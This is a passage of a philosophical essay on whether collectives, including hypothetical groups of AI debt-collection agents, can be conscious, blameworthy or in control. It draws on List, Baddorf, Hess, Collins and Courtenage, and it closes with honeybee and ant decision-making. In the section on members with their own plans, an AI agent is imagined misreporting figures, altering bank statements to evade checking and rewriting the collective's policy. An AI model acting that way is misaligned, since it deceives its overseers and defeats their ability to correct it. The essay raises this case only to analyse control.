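In *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018), List replies to Schwitzgebel and tentatively argues that groups can be agents without being conscious. He relies on the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal unity. Roughly, one divides a system where the division does the least damage and measures how much of its power to shape its own past and future states is lost. This loss is the system's integrated information. Each light-sensitive element in a digital camera's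 sensor works on its own, so cutting the sensor in half loses nothing, and its integrated information is zero. A cut through the parts of the brain that support consciousness would destroy a great deal of this power.

Employees talk and send one another reports, but far less information passes between two employees' brains than within either one. List therefore thinks that a company can be organised enough to have goals and act on them, but not integrated enough to feel anything. Philosophers have not settled this. According to Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, Kramer sides with Schwitzgebel in a 2021 paper.

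The theory also has an exclusion rule: when two systems overlap, only the one with more integrated information can be conscious. An employee overlaps with her company because she is part of it. Her brain is far more integrated than the company, so she is conscious and the company is not. If the company became more integrated than her brain, the rule implies that it would become conscious and she would lose her separate consciousness, even if she went on working as before.

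Many people find it hard to believe that a conscious whole could have conscious parts, but an example in Block's 1978 paper counts against ruling this out. He imagined tiny intelligent beings who fly ships that behave exactly like the particles of ordinary matter. If you lived among them long enough, the food you ate and the air you breathed would gradually replace the matter in your body with their ships. It would be strange if you stopped feeling pain merely because intelligent beings were flying the ships that made up your body.

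The exclusion rule is a problem for companies but not for a collective of AI agents that feel nothing, because such a collective has no conscious member to take precedence. However, the theory measures physical causes inside the hardware, not the messages that programs exchange. Tononi and his collaborator Christof Koch hold that a conventional digital computer has almost no integrated information whatever program it runs, even one that simulates a human brain. On this view, agents on ordinary chips could not produce consciousness by exchanging more or better messages.

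So nobody can use the full theory against group consciousness and also hold that doing the right jobs is enough for consciousness. The theory is controversial, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. List's point about how little information passes between people's heads has some force without the theory, because on many other views consciousness also depends on making information widely available within a system.

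### Baddorf's argument from consciousness to blame

Most philosophers who write about group agents agree that groups feel nothing. Baddorf argues that this matters for accountability, the sense of responsibility that makes anger fitting. He grants that a group can have a character worth despising and can be answerable for bad judgments. His argument is:

1. If collectives cannot be phenomenally conscious, they have no minds.
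2. If collectives have no minds, they cannot be accountable in their own right.
3. Collectives cannot be phenomenally conscious.
4. So collectives cannot be accountable in their own right.

Premise 3 is the least controversial for human groups. Baddorf adds that if companies could be conscious, we might cause them pain and would have reason not to, but nobody thinks about companies that way. He sets Block's nation aside because nobody is likely to create a collective with the necessary complexity soon. That prediction is reasonable, but it cannot refute the ambitious version of the compositional argument, which is about what could exist.

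For premise 1 he relies on a theory of mind that Terence Horgan and Uriah Kriegel defend. On this theory, a written sentence is about something only because of its connection with minds, whereas a conscious experience is about something by its own nature. Unconscious states, such as a memory that nobody is recalling, count as mental because they have the right causal connections with someone's conscious states. A company has no conscious states of its own for unconscious ones to connect to. Even a shared office calendar that worked as a memory would therefore belong to the employees' minds, not to a separate company mind. If AI agents feel nothing, the debt collectors' folder would not belong to any mind.

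Baddorf supports this theory by pointing out that it classifies viruses and printed sentences as mindless, and that it attributes minds to imaginary creatures that watch the weather but have no ability or inclination to act. The theory also implies that a philosophical zombie, a being that functions exactly as a person does but feels nothing, has no mind, which functionalists would reject. Baddorf accepts that readers unconvinced by the theory can treat his conclusion as conditional on it.

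Baddorf defends premise 2 in two ways. He begins with Shoemaker's account of anger, on which an injured person wants the offender to feel something of what the injury was like. A company cannot feel anything, so Baddorf thinks that Acme's equivalent of guilt does not give the injured person what he wants. He then gives the example of a gym teacher who might embarrass a pupil so that the pupil concentrates on his mistakes, apologises to his teammates and plays better. The embarrassment plays the same role as guilt does in Björnsson and Hess's account, although the pupil has done nothing morally wrong. Baddorf concludes that they have shown only that companies can be answerable.

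This is the stronger of his two defences, partly because it does not depend on the theory of mind. It goes directly from the absence of feeling to the absence of accountability, so it could succeed even if premise 1 is false. But it relies on Shoemaker's account of anger, and Talbert noted that people also blame the dead, who will never feel anything again. Baddorf could reply that a dead man was once able to feel what he had done, whereas a company never was. The reply is fair, but it bases the requirement on what kind of being the wrongdoer was instead of what blame can achieve now, and that change still needs an argument.

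Baddorf's other defence starts from the view, which he favours, that a company's beliefs and goals are about something only because an ideal observer would find it useful to interpret them that way. He thinks it would be wrong for someone's accountability to depend on what is useful to an observer. But the same view might apply to a person's unconscious prejudices, and we do blame people who act on those. Baddorf notices this and suggests that we may be blaming them for failing to control the prejudice.

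Even if Baddorf is right, there may be practical reasons to keep blaming companies. *Zombies Incorporated* compares companies to philosophical zombies and denies that they have mental states, but recommends including them in some practices of responsibility because this may help them behave better. As with language models, better behaviour would not show that the blame is deserved.

### Moral agency without feeling

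Immanuel Kant based morality on reason, so his theory is a natural place to look for a moral agent without feelings. Hess (2018), in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?*, considers three increasingly demanding standards for being a Kantian moral agent:

- acting on principles that everyone could follow, and treating people as ends in themselves;
- giving oneself such principles, treating one's own "humanity" as an end and acting out of respect for the moral law;
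- drawing, as far as necessary, on the insights that empathy provides.

Hess argues that a firm can meet all three standards without phenomenal consciousness. Haksar's Kantian would disagree, since he requires the group to have an inner life of its own. But if Hess is right about what Kantian agency involves, the inner life is an extra requirement that needs its own defence. The standard that mentions empathy is the hardest to apply to AI, because a firm has employees who can empathise, while a group of unfeeling AI agents would have to get the insights empathy provides second-hand, for instance from what people have written about being hurt.

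Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that second-hand knowledge can be enough for moral agency. She imagines building a robot with every capacity we can give it except consciousness. To be a moral agent, it would need to act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why actions are wrong. She examines each of these capacities and finds that none requires feeling. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a pen to write with, without any accompanying experience. A robot that had never been in pain would not know how pain feels, but it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do, and it could change its decision for these reasons.

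Understanding is the most disputed capacity. Carissa Véliz, whom Semler discusses, argues that a moral agent need not have experienced every kind of pain but must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler answers that a little experience of one's own does little to help one understand what others feel. Someone who has felt only ordinary sadness does not know what depression is like, and we can understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without being able to imagine its suffering. These examples show that some experience of pain is not enough for moral understanding, but they do not show that it is unnecessary, because the people in them have all felt something. Semler admits that her claim is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She thinks it is now up to her opponents to say what feeling adds.

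Her argument applies more directly to AI collectives than the defences of companies do, because she explicitly allows for moral agents that contain no consciousness. A company's employees have feelings, even if the company as a whole does not. She concedes that she will not convince those who, like Shoemaker, put emotions at the centre of responsibility. So she and Baddorf could both be right, if acting for moral reasons doesn't require feelings but deserving someone's anger does.

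### Feelings that belong to the members

Collins agrees with Baddorf that blame requires something like feeling, but thinks companies have it. She argues that if a company can understand moral questions by having the right internal procedures, a present-day machine should be able to as well. The machine can also have evidence and make choices, so it would meet the conditions List and Pettit set for responsibility. But Collins thinks no such machine is blameworthy, so she concludes that the conditions must leave something out.

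Collins gives three reasons for thinking the missing condition is a capacity for feeling. First, Robert Sparrow argued in a 2007 article about military robots that a machine cannot be responsible unless we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment requires suffering. Second, on some recent accounts, the aim of blame is to make its target feel remorse. Third, according to Shoemaker, a wrongdoer can be forgiven only if it can sincerely feel remorse. She therefore adds a fourth condition, the capacity for "moral self-awareness", a felt awareness of one's own past, present or future wrongdoing.

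Companies get this awareness from their members. When an employee takes up the company's point of view and feels "I have done wrong", where "I" refers to the company, Collins counts the awareness as the company's, provided that the employee has it within her role, because of that role and while performing it. She compares this with the humiliation a lecturer may feel when her university falls in the international rankings. Even if the lecturer privately cares nothing for rankings, she may feel humiliated as a member of staff, and Collins regards that humiliation as the university's own. The lecturer's hunger is not the university's, because her role does not require her to be hungry.

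Collins attributes the whole emotion of humiliation to the university, because humiliation includes caring about the rankings and that attitude comes from the university. She accepts that only the lecturer feels it, just as only the spokeswoman's mouth moves when she makes a statement for the university. This answer may satisfy someone who thinks blame requires remorse somewhere in the organisation, but it will not satisfy Baddorf, who wants whoever did the wrong to feel the remorse and would treat the lecturer's humiliation as a state of the lecturer's mind.

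On her account, if AI agents feel nothing, a collective made up only of them fails a condition that a company staffed by people with the same procedures meets, because none of the agents can supply the felt part of remorse. If Acme replaced its staff one at a time with such agents, and they did the same work, Björnsson and Hess would say that Acme could still be guilty as long as its procedures worked as before. On Collins's account, it would stop being blameworthy when the last person who could feel remorse on its behalf left.

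Conversely, if the collective already met the other conditions, its owner could make it blameworthy by hiring one person for a role in which she might regret what it did. It is hard to believe that hiring her would make the pensioner's anger at the collective fitting.

A person has feelings although individual neurons have none, so a whole need not get its feelings from its members. Collins sets aside the possibility that groups are conscious through their organisation, but only for realistic groups with "human-like members", which leaves room for other groups to be conscious in this way. A collective of AI agents might therefore feel remorse that doesn't come from its members, as a person does, but only if its organisation could produce consciousness. Block's example was meant to cast doubt on that possibility, but a materialist who accepts Schwitzgebel's reasoning cannot rule it out.

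## Whether the whole, its members or its makers are in control

Responsibility requires control as well as moral judgment. Even a collective that could feel remorse would have nothing to feel remorse for if it had only done what somebody else made it do. Control is harder to locate in a collective than in a person, because a person's neurons have no plans of their own, while a company's employees do and AI agents may. AI agents also have makers, who chose the agents' goals in advance. If one of the five debt collectors was using the other four, or the engineers were using all five, the collective was more like a tool than a wrongdoer.

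### Guidance control

An agent is responsive to reasons if it can recognise reasons, including moral ones, and act differently when those reasons differ. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built an influential theory of responsibility on this idea. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) distinguishes two kinds of control. Someone has regulative control if she could have done something else. She has guidance control if she steers what she actually does in the right way, whether or not she could have done something else.

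Fischer thinks responsibility requires only guidance control, partly because of a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt invented. Suppose a woman decides to post a threatening letter. Without her knowledge, a device in her brain would have made her post it if she had hesitated, but she doesn't hesitate, so the device does nothing. She could not have avoided posting the letter, yet it seems fair to blame her. List (2023) replies in *Do group agents have free will?* that the example still contains two possibilities, since she might have chosen to post the letter or the device might have forced her to. Fischer and List disagree about whether alternatives matter, but both would hold the woman responsible.

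More exactly, a person has guidance control of an action when the process that leads to it, such as ordinary deliberation, is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. Fischer says "moderately" because he requires more of a person's ability to recognise reasons than of her ability to act on them. A woman who sees that a receipt counts against sending the letter should also see that a court ruling in the man's favour does, but she need not always act on what she sees. Alfred Mele objected with the case of Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years, though he would run out if the house caught fire. Because Fred would act on that one reason, the theory counts him as responsible for staying in. Mele finds this too harsh, and Fischer is willing to require a stronger ability to act on reasons.

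How reliably an agent must act on the reasons it recognises matters for AI agents. An agent that can list the objections to a threatening letter, but sends nearly every such letter anyway, recognises reasons far better than it reacts to them. On the original theory, it might be enough for control that some objection would stop the agent, but on a stricter version that would not be enough.

The mechanism must also be the agent's own. People usually make it their own as they grow up, by coming to see that their choices have effects and accepting that others may fairly praise or resent them for those choices. Both beliefs must rest on evidence. Phil, another of Mele's characters, is convinced that nobody is ever a fair target of blame, so by this test he would not be responsible. Fischer is prepared to drop the requirement that agents see themselves as fair targets. If it were kept, a developer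 could exempt an AI system from blame by training it to deny that blame is fair. The evidence requirement guards against the opposite trick of training a system to announce that it accepts blame.

### When members have their own plans

In 2006, Ishtiyaque Haji and Michael McKenna doubted that companies have enough control to be responsible. Haji thought collectives would struggle to count as the ultimate originators of what they do. On his standard, an agent's beliefs and desires must not come from processes that completely bypass its capacity to deliberate and reflect. McKenna doubted that real companies respond to a wide enough range of reasons. For example, a firm may respond to every change in the price of solvent but not to its neighbours' fear.

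In *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, Hess replies that most of these difficulties come from older accounts of what a group is. On her account, a company acts freely when it acts from its own commitments and through its own reasons-responsive mechanisms, which need not involve a meeting. She thinks a company can discover that it is damaging the environment even if no employee has noticed. As evidence accumulates in its files and costs mount, departments adjust one by one until the company has a habit of cleaner production.

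It is doubtful that this company has recognised a moral reason, because it might have ignored any damage that cost it nothing. Björnsson and Hess's point about Acme is a better answer to McKenna. They say a company can use its employees' minds, since someone there will know what it is like to live beside a dirty river.

The remaining worry is that the employees, rather than Acme, are in control. Björnsson and Hess reply that a person's decisions also depend on events inside her that she does not choose. Nobody concludes that her neurons control her, as long as her own commitments and reasoning normally shape how those events influence her. Likewise, employees' actions do not undermine Acme's control as long as Acme's commitments "largely and reliably" shape how those actions influence it.

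This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that depending on members is enough to remove control. But it rests mostly on the proviso, which neurons satisfy much more easily than members with plans do. Suppose the debt collectors have a policy of writing only to people who owe money, and of using the letters that bring in the most. Suppose also that the selecting agent has acquired its own goal of keeping as many letters as possible going out, perhaps because its developers rewarded it for being busy.

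If the agent pursues this goal by doing its job well, nothing is wrong. Most employees work for wages rather than for love of the company's mission, and the company remains in control because their private aims lead them to do what it wants.

But the agent might instead falsely report that harsh letters earn the most. The other four believe it, and the collective sends threats. The collective is still in control in one respect, since it is following its own policy and would have sent milder letters with the correct figures. Its excuse is ignorance, much like that of a driver who hits a bicycle she could not see because of an undetected fault in her optic nerve.

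Unlike a damaged nerve, the selecting agent may try to evade correction. If the other agents start to check the report against the bank statements, it may alter the statements, whereas the nerve does nothing to evade an eye test. A tumour can become resistant to treatment, but it can't read the treatment plan and act to defeat it. A collective's commitments reliably shape its members' influence only if they do so even when a member is trying to prevent it.

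The agent might go further and rewrite the policy in the shared folder, so that the collective now aims to send as many letters as it can. Hess holds that a belief imposed on a company against its existing commitments isn't the company's own, and compares this to brainwashing. Yet Björnsson and Hess allow that a company's commitment can be its own even if it began with a member who abused the system, as long as it guides the company's actions in the relevant way. The two claims are compatible if ownership depends on how the rest of the collective can treat the new policy. The policy has become theirs if they can check it against their remaining commitments and reject it, but choose to keep it, whereas if they obey whatever the folder contains, the agent that writes to the folder is in control.

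List's account of causal control in *Do group agents have free will?* gives a way to test this. A group's intention is the cause that makes the difference to an action if two things are true:

- without the intention, other things being equal, the group would not have acted;
- with the intention, it would still have acted in slightly different circumstances.

If the collective gave up collecting debts but the selecting agent got the letters sent anyway, the first condition would fail and the threats would be the agent's doing. Somebody has to check for this when a collective's members have goals, although the question doesn't arise for a healthy brain.

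### A verdict that most members reject

A collective can also depart from its members' views without deception. Suppose the debt firm adds three agents that vote on each case before a letter goes out. P is the claim that the man at the address is the person who borrowed the money, and Q is the claim that the debt is still unpaid. The firm wants to send a letter only if both are true. In the pensioner's case the agents vote as follows.

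| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | yes | yes | yes |
| Second agent | yes | no | no |
| Third agent | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". This is a discursive dilemma, and the builder has to choose a rule. If the agents vote directly on whether to send the letter, no letter is sent. Under the premise-based procedure, they vote on P and Q separately and a program draws the conclusion. The collective then judges that the pensioner owes the money and writes to him, although two of the three agents disagree.

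With only two premises, at least one member must agree with the collective, because fewer than half the voters reject P and fewer than half reject Q, which leaves at least one voter who accepts both. With three premises, the collective can reach a verdict that no member accepts. Under the premise-based procedure, Copp's university committee would have given the lecturer the post that all its members voted to refuse, and *Do group agents have free will?* describes a company board that installs a safety device every director opposes.

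Nobody could work out the collective's view of whether the pensioner owes money just from the agents' views on that question, as a small change to the table shows. Suppose the second and third agents now reject both P and Q. All three vote on "P and Q" exactly as before, one in favour and two against. But P and Q each lose by two votes to one, so the premise-based procedure now rejects "P and Q". The collective's view still supervenes on the whole pattern of the agents' votes, because it cannot change unless some vote or the rule changes.

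This helps the case for group agents. If the letter goes out, our explanation has to mention what the collective judged, because most of the agents did not think the man owed money.

But a collective can reach a judgment distinct from its members' judgments without being responsible for it. Suppose three sensors in a greenhouse each report whether the air is too hot and whether the soil is too dry, and a controller starts the sprinkler when majorities report both. With the votes in the table, the sprinkler would start although only one sensor reported both conditions, and nobody would blame the greenhouse if a seedling drowned. Unlike the sensors, the voting agents can talk about fairness, but the voting procedure doesn't use that ability. It counts answers about names and payments, and has no step at which the collective considers whether to frighten someone when the vote is divided.

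The collective is not necessarily to blame when no single agent is. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes another possibility. Two factories each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms will kill the fish in a river. Factory A decides first, and factory B sees what it does. If A dumps its waste, neither factory is responsible for killing the fish under a definition that requires an agent to have been able to guarantee a better outcome. A could not have guaranteed that the fish would live, because B might have killed them anyway, and B could not save them once A had acted. But A could have guaranteed that there would be no such gap in responsibility by holding back, because the fish's survival would then have depended on B alone. A is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for killing the fish, which the paper calls second-order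 responsibility.

They prove that if *n* agents act once each in a fixed sequence, and the outcome is unacceptable, at least one agent is responsible at some order no higher than *n*. Their definition requires an agent to have had a suitable strategy, but not to be capable of moral judgment, so we cannot use the theorem to decide whom to resent. In the voting case, though, it does suggest looking first at the engineer who chose the premise-based procedure, if she knew that it could result in sending letters most of the agents opposed.

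### Does design excuse the collective?

That engineer also chose the collective's goals. She might have to answer for the threats for that reason, and some philosophers would add that her choice excuses the collective. They rely on a comparison with secret manipulation:

1. A person is not responsible for what she does if others have secretly given her the very beliefs and desires that lead her to do it.
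2. The designers of an AI system give it the beliefs and desires that lead it to act, in a way that is relevantly similar.
3. So an AI system is not responsible for what it does.

Robert Kane calls the kind of manipulation in the first premise covert nonconstraining control. The victim does what she wants and nothing stops her, but someone else has chosen what she wants. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, uses this idea to argue that machines are permanently excused. He distinguishes it from limiting someone's options. If X blocks everything Y could do except harm Z, Y may still be responsible, because Y may really want to harm Z. If X instead alters Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of doing anything else, Y is excused. Courtenage thinks design alters a machine's mind in this second way, because its makers need some assurance that it will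 pursue their goal.

He considers whether a machine could escape by choosing at random or by rewriting its own program. Randomness does not help, because the designers decided that the machine should act on the random result. He argues that rewriting does not help either, because the machine evaluates its program by standards that come from the original design. But people face a similar regress. A woman who revises her values relies on values she already has, and the earliest of these came from her genes and her parents. List points out that if freedom required control over everything that made us who we are, nobody would be free. He also notes that parents help make their children who they are but are not responsible for what those children do as adults.

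Courtenage allows for this, conceding that a machine with a sufficiently general design might be free enough to be responsible. His example is a robot that has the broad goal of making people happy and must learn for itself how to do it. He doesn't say how general the design must be. A language model is hard to place, since its developers train it for a very wide range of tasks but also deliberately shape how it responds. The debt collectors are an easier case, since their rule for choosing letters gives them a narrow goal that leads fairly directly to threats.

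Companies have designers too, but Courtenage argues that this doesn't excuse them, because a company depends on members whose wills lie outside its design. A board can adopt an environmental policy because the directors themselves care about rivers, whatever the founders wanted. The designers' manipulation of the company is therefore only partial, and he thinks only total manipulation excuses. A machine's users and developers don't make its manipulation partial in this way, because they are associated with the machine but are not parts of it.

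The exception does not apply if no member is human. The members of a collective of AI agents are themselves designed, so on Courtenage's argument the collective is excused along with them. This holds even when the members and the collective have different designers, because the exception requires members with free wills, and a second designer does not give them free will. One might object that the debt firm did not train the language model, so the model's dispositions lie outside the firm's design, as the directors' love of rivers lies outside the founders'. But a woman is still not free if two hypnotists have worked on her without consulting each other. Her actions may surprise them both, but they still come from what the hypnotists implanted.

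Courtenage thinks a whole needs free parts to be free only if somebody designed it. Nobody designed the person, so the fact that she is free without free neurons does not refute him. However, the line between members and associates is less clear than he suggests. Hess counts someone as a member of a company if her actions consistently shape its point of view and it consistently shapes hers, whatever her job title. A supervisor who reads the debt collectors' letters every day and keeps revising their policy could meet that test. If she does, the collective has a human member, and Courtenage's exception for designed collectives with free members applies to it.

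Some collectives may have no designer. List mentions that evolutionary computing, in which programs vary and the more successful ones survive, could produce AI systems that nobody designed. More simply, agents belonging to several companies might start trading and settle into a stable arrangement that nobody planned. The manipulation objection would still apply to the individual agents that people designed, but nobody would have chosen the collective's goals.

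Whether this makes the collective more responsible depends on why manipulation is an excuse. Suppose a hypnotist turns a gentle man cruel overnight, and lightning has the same effect on his twin. If both have an excuse, it can't be that someone manipulated them, because nobody manipulated the twin. Haji offers a better explanation, that the change bypassed each man's capacity to reflect. On that explanation, a collective doesn't gain control just by lacking a designer, and a designed collective can still have control if its designer made it able to examine its goals and give them up for good reasons.

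Haji's standard is hard to apply to a new system, because the system had no earlier capacity to reflect that its makers could have bypassed. The same is true of a baby, yet people come to own values they acquired before they could question them. The important question for both is whether they can question those values later. The debt collectors can't, because none of the five has the job of asking whether letters should be judged by income.

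### What would joining other agents add?

A more basic difficulty is that a single language model already consists of a vast number of simple units that do arithmetic, none of which is responsible for anything. So the modest version of the compositional argument already applies to a single AI agent, and the fact that its parts aren't responsible is no reason to deny that it is. The ambitious version also requires that the single agent be incapable of responsibility, as a neuron is, and that the collective be capable of it.

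A defender therefore has to say what the agent lacks and how joining other agents supplies it. If one agent's billions of connected units are not enough, it isn't obvious why five such agents exchanging messages would be. They could be without contradiction, since a neuron is also a complex whole that lacks what the person has. But we can say roughly what joining neurons adds. A person can bring together faces, memories and arguments that no single neuron has access to, whereas an AI agent can already have a great deal of information in one place.

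Memory is one candidate. A language model has only its training and whatever text the wrapper sends it, so an agent with no stored notes would forget the pensioner as soon as his case closed. A collective could keep a record of everyone it had wronged, but a builder could give the same record to a single agent. Besides, a woman who will remember nothing tomorrow can still see today that a threat is wrong. Memory helps a wrongdoer learn from an act and answer for it, but the act can be an avoidable wrong without it.

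Persistence gives the collective a clearer advantage. If the five agents stop running on Friday and the firm starts five new ones on Monday with the same folder and rules, it is fairly natural to say that the same collective is still at work. List similarly says that new managers and employees do not absolve Exxon, whose own scientists made accurate climate predictions decades ago while the company went on to disparage such science in public. So the pensioner could complain to a lasting collective even after every agent that wronged him had gone. But he might also be able to complain to a single agent restarted from its own notes, and lasting a long time is not evidence of control.

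Stable commitments are the most promising candidate. The same model may approve a letter on one run and reject it on the next, because the request is worded differently or because the model picks its words partly at random, so it hardly has a policy. A group can be steadier. If each of five agents has an 80 per cent chance of judging a letter correctly, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right about 94 per cent of the time. But five copies of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes, and if all their mistakes are shared, the majority is no more accurate than a single copy.

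It is also unclear what the extra agents contribute. A program that asks one model the same question five times and counts the answers does the same calculations whether its builder calls it five agents or one careful agent. Any steadiness that matters for responsibility comes from the procedure, which a single agent can also use.

Guidance control requires more than stability. A rule in a locked file is stable, but a collective that followed it would keep threatening the pensioner after he had proved that he owed nothing. The collective needs commitments that survive a change of wording but can be revised for a good reason.

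Dividing the work might help a collective act on reasons that its members separately might only be able to recite. Suppose that one agent sees the accounts and the draft letters, its only task is to say whether each letter would wrong the recipient, and the mail program sends nothing without its approval. The sending agent on its own might have known what to say about threats and sent them anyway. With the veto, a letter that the reviewing agent judges wrong does not go out. That would make the collective more reasons-responsive, provided that the veto holds for the whole system.

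The defender also faces a dilemma. If the checking agent really judges that a letter would wrong someone, then one member is capable of moral judgment, and the collective resembles a company more than a brain. If it does not, the judgment has to come from how the veto, the accounts and the other agents fit together. But a veto that protects the pensioner does not show that the system has judged anything to be wrong.

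## What ant and bee colonies show

A honeybee swarm chooses where to live, although no bee decides for the rest and few scouts see more than one of the possible sites. The ambitious version of the compositional argument needs a group that does something its members cannot do alone, and a swarm comes closer to this than any company does. Biologists understand the swarm's decision process well enough to compare the equations that describe it with equations that describe a brain. But people don't resent a swarm for where it settles, so the comparison also tests how much a likeness to brains can establish.

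### How a swarm chooses a home

In spring, several thousand workers leave a hive with their mother queen and gather in a cluster nearby. A few hundred of the oldest bees go out as scouts. A scout that finds a promising hollow inspects it, flies back and does a waggle dance on the cluster to indicate the site's direction and distance. The better the site, the longer she tends to dance. Bees that follow her dance fly out, inspect the hollow for themselves and may then dance for it. Each scout dances less after each return visit and eventually stops, so support for a site declines unless new dancers replace those that stop.

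The choice ends when the number of scouts supporting one site reaches a threshold that biologists call a quorum. Scouts then make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up for flight, and the swarm leaves.

Scouts also interrupt one another's dances with stop signals, which Seeley and five colleagues (2011) studied in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*. A bee gives a stop signal by butting a dancer, usually with her head, while vibrating for a fraction of a second. Of the 40 dancers the team filmed at close range, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals and stopped dancing an average of 36 seconds after the signals began. A single signal seldom has an immediate effect, but the dancer becomes more likely to stop as signals accumulate.

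The team then took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nest holes and gave each a choice of two identical boxes. They painted scouts at one box pink and scouts at the other yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own. After the piping began, they received 185 from the other colour and 210 from their own, about what one would expect if scouts ignored which box a dancer was advertising. The researchers think these later signals help get all the scouts back on the cluster before it flies. In two more swarms offered only one box, 26 per cent of dancers received stop signals during the choice, compared with 66 per cent when there were two boxes.

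The difference between 213 and 24 is too large to be an accident, although it comes from only two swarms. The researchers did not test whether a swarm fails to choose when stop signals are blocked, so their evidence that swarms need these signals comes from a mathematical model.

### Two groups of bees, two groups of neurons

The model resembles an older model of how brains choose. In *How a biological decision network can implement a statistically optimal test*, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues describe experiments in which monkeys watch a field of moving dots. Most of the dots move at random, the rest drift left or right, and the monkey has to look in the direction of the drift. Neurons that respond to motion fire so irregularly that a decision based on their activity at any one moment would often be wrong. Other neurons seem to add up these signals, and after about half a second the total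 is a much better guide to the direction of the drift.

Marius Usher and James McClelland modelled this as a race between two populations of neurons, one for each answer. If *y*₁ and *y*₂ are their levels of activity, then:

rate of change of *y*₁ = *I*₁ − *k* *y*₁ − *w* *y*₂ + noise

rate of change of *y*₂ = *I*₂ − *k* *y*₂ − *w* *y*₁ + noise

*I*₁ and *I*₂ are the average strengths of the evidence for each answer. The constant *k* (the leak) is the rate at which activity fades by itself, and the constant *w* (the inhibition) is how strongly each population suppresses the other. The first population to reach a fixed threshold determines the answer.

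Subtracting the second equation from the first shows what inhibition does:

rate of change of (*y*₁ − *y*₂) = (*I*₁ − *I*₂) + (*w* − *k*)(*y*₁ − *y*₂) + noise

If the leak is stronger than the inhibition, any lead fades and early evidence is lost. If the inhibition is stronger, a lead reinforces itself, and early luck can determine the decision. When the two are equal, the middle term disappears and the network adds up the difference in evidence. Bogacz and colleagues show that it then carries out the statistical test with the shortest average decision time for a given error rate.

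James Marshall and colleagues applied the same analysis to insects in *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies* (2009). They argued that colonies may also be able to choose in this optimal way, because separate groups of insects gather evidence for the alternatives until one group reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the choice slower but more accurate.

For a swarm, let *A* and *B* be the shares of scouts committed to two equally good sites, and *U* the share committed to neither. In a model that Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, use, four things change *A*:

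rate of change of *A* = *γU* + *ρUA* − *αA* − *βAB*

Uncommitted scouts discover the site by themselves at rate *γ*, and dancers recruit them at rate *ρ*. Committed scouts abandon the site at rate *α*, which corresponds to the leak. The last term represents stop signals, which correspond to inhibition and depend on how often supporters of the two sites meet.

Suppose 30 per cent of scouts support the first site and 10 per cent the second. Stop signals then remove the same number of supporters from each site, but that number is three times as large a share of the smaller group, so a small lead tends to grow. If scouts instead gave stop signals to every dancer they met, both groups would lose the same share, and the leader would gain no advantage. This is why it matters that scouts gave the signals mostly to dancers for the other box. In the analysis by Seeley's team, a swarm stays divided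 between two equal sites if its scouts give stop signals indiscriminately, but picks one of the two at random if they target the signals often enough.

A tie can be useful, however. In *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013) found that at a given strength of stop signalling, the model swarm stays divided between two poor sites but quickly chooses between two good ones. While it is divided, some scouts remain uncommitted and may find a better site. If the signalling grew stronger over time, the swarm would eventually settle for a poor site before its food ran out.

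The parallel has limits. The 2009 proposal relied on scouts converting one another directly from one site to the other, and Seeley's team showed that with even a slight leak, this produces a permanent tie between equal sites. The newer model breaks the tie, but Pais and colleagues present evidence that it was not optimal at the settings they studied. Reina and colleagues predict from simulations that swarms also obey Weber's law, under which the smallest detectable difference between two weights grows in proportion to the weights. The only earlier test they knew of, in rock ants, did not show this pattern.

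More importantly, the model covers one kind of choice, a small part of what a brain does. According to *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* (2017), even the most complex collective circuits known in insects are simple compared with the neural circuits a single ant uses to find her way home.

### What colonies do better than their members

*The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* points out that an animal and its group, unlike a neuron and a brain, often face the same problem. Researchers can therefore give a single ant and a group of ants the same task and compare the results to measure what joining together adds.

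Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in fragile places such as hollow acorns and often have to move. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes how they do it. A scout that finds a suitable site slowly leads a nestmate there, which biologists call a tandem run. The recruit assesses the site herself and may recruit others in turn. Scouts recruit faster to better sites, so numbers grow faster there. Once enough ants are inside, scouts switch to carrying their nestmates, which is quicker.

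Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt gave lone ants and whole colonies the same choices of nest. In one experiment, they offered a dark nest with a wide entrance and a brighter nest with a narrow one. These ants like darkness and narrow entrances, so each nest was better in one respect. The researchers then added a decoy, a third nest clearly worse than one of the two but not the other. The decoy shifted the preferences of lone ants but not those of colonies. It should have had no effect on either, since neither had reason to pick it. In another experiment, lone ants chose worse among eight nests than between two, while colonies still chose well among eight. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* sums up these findings and adds that colonies also did better than individuals when two nests were hard to tell apart.

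But lone ants did better than colonies when the difference was easy to perceive. Sasaki, Pratt and their collaborators explain both results by recruitment, which amplifies both small differences and early mistakes. Testing ants alone is also an unfair measure of their ability. Sasaki, Pratt and Alex Kacelnik note in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* that a worker rarely has to choose without her colony, and that evolution did not shape her to succeed alone.

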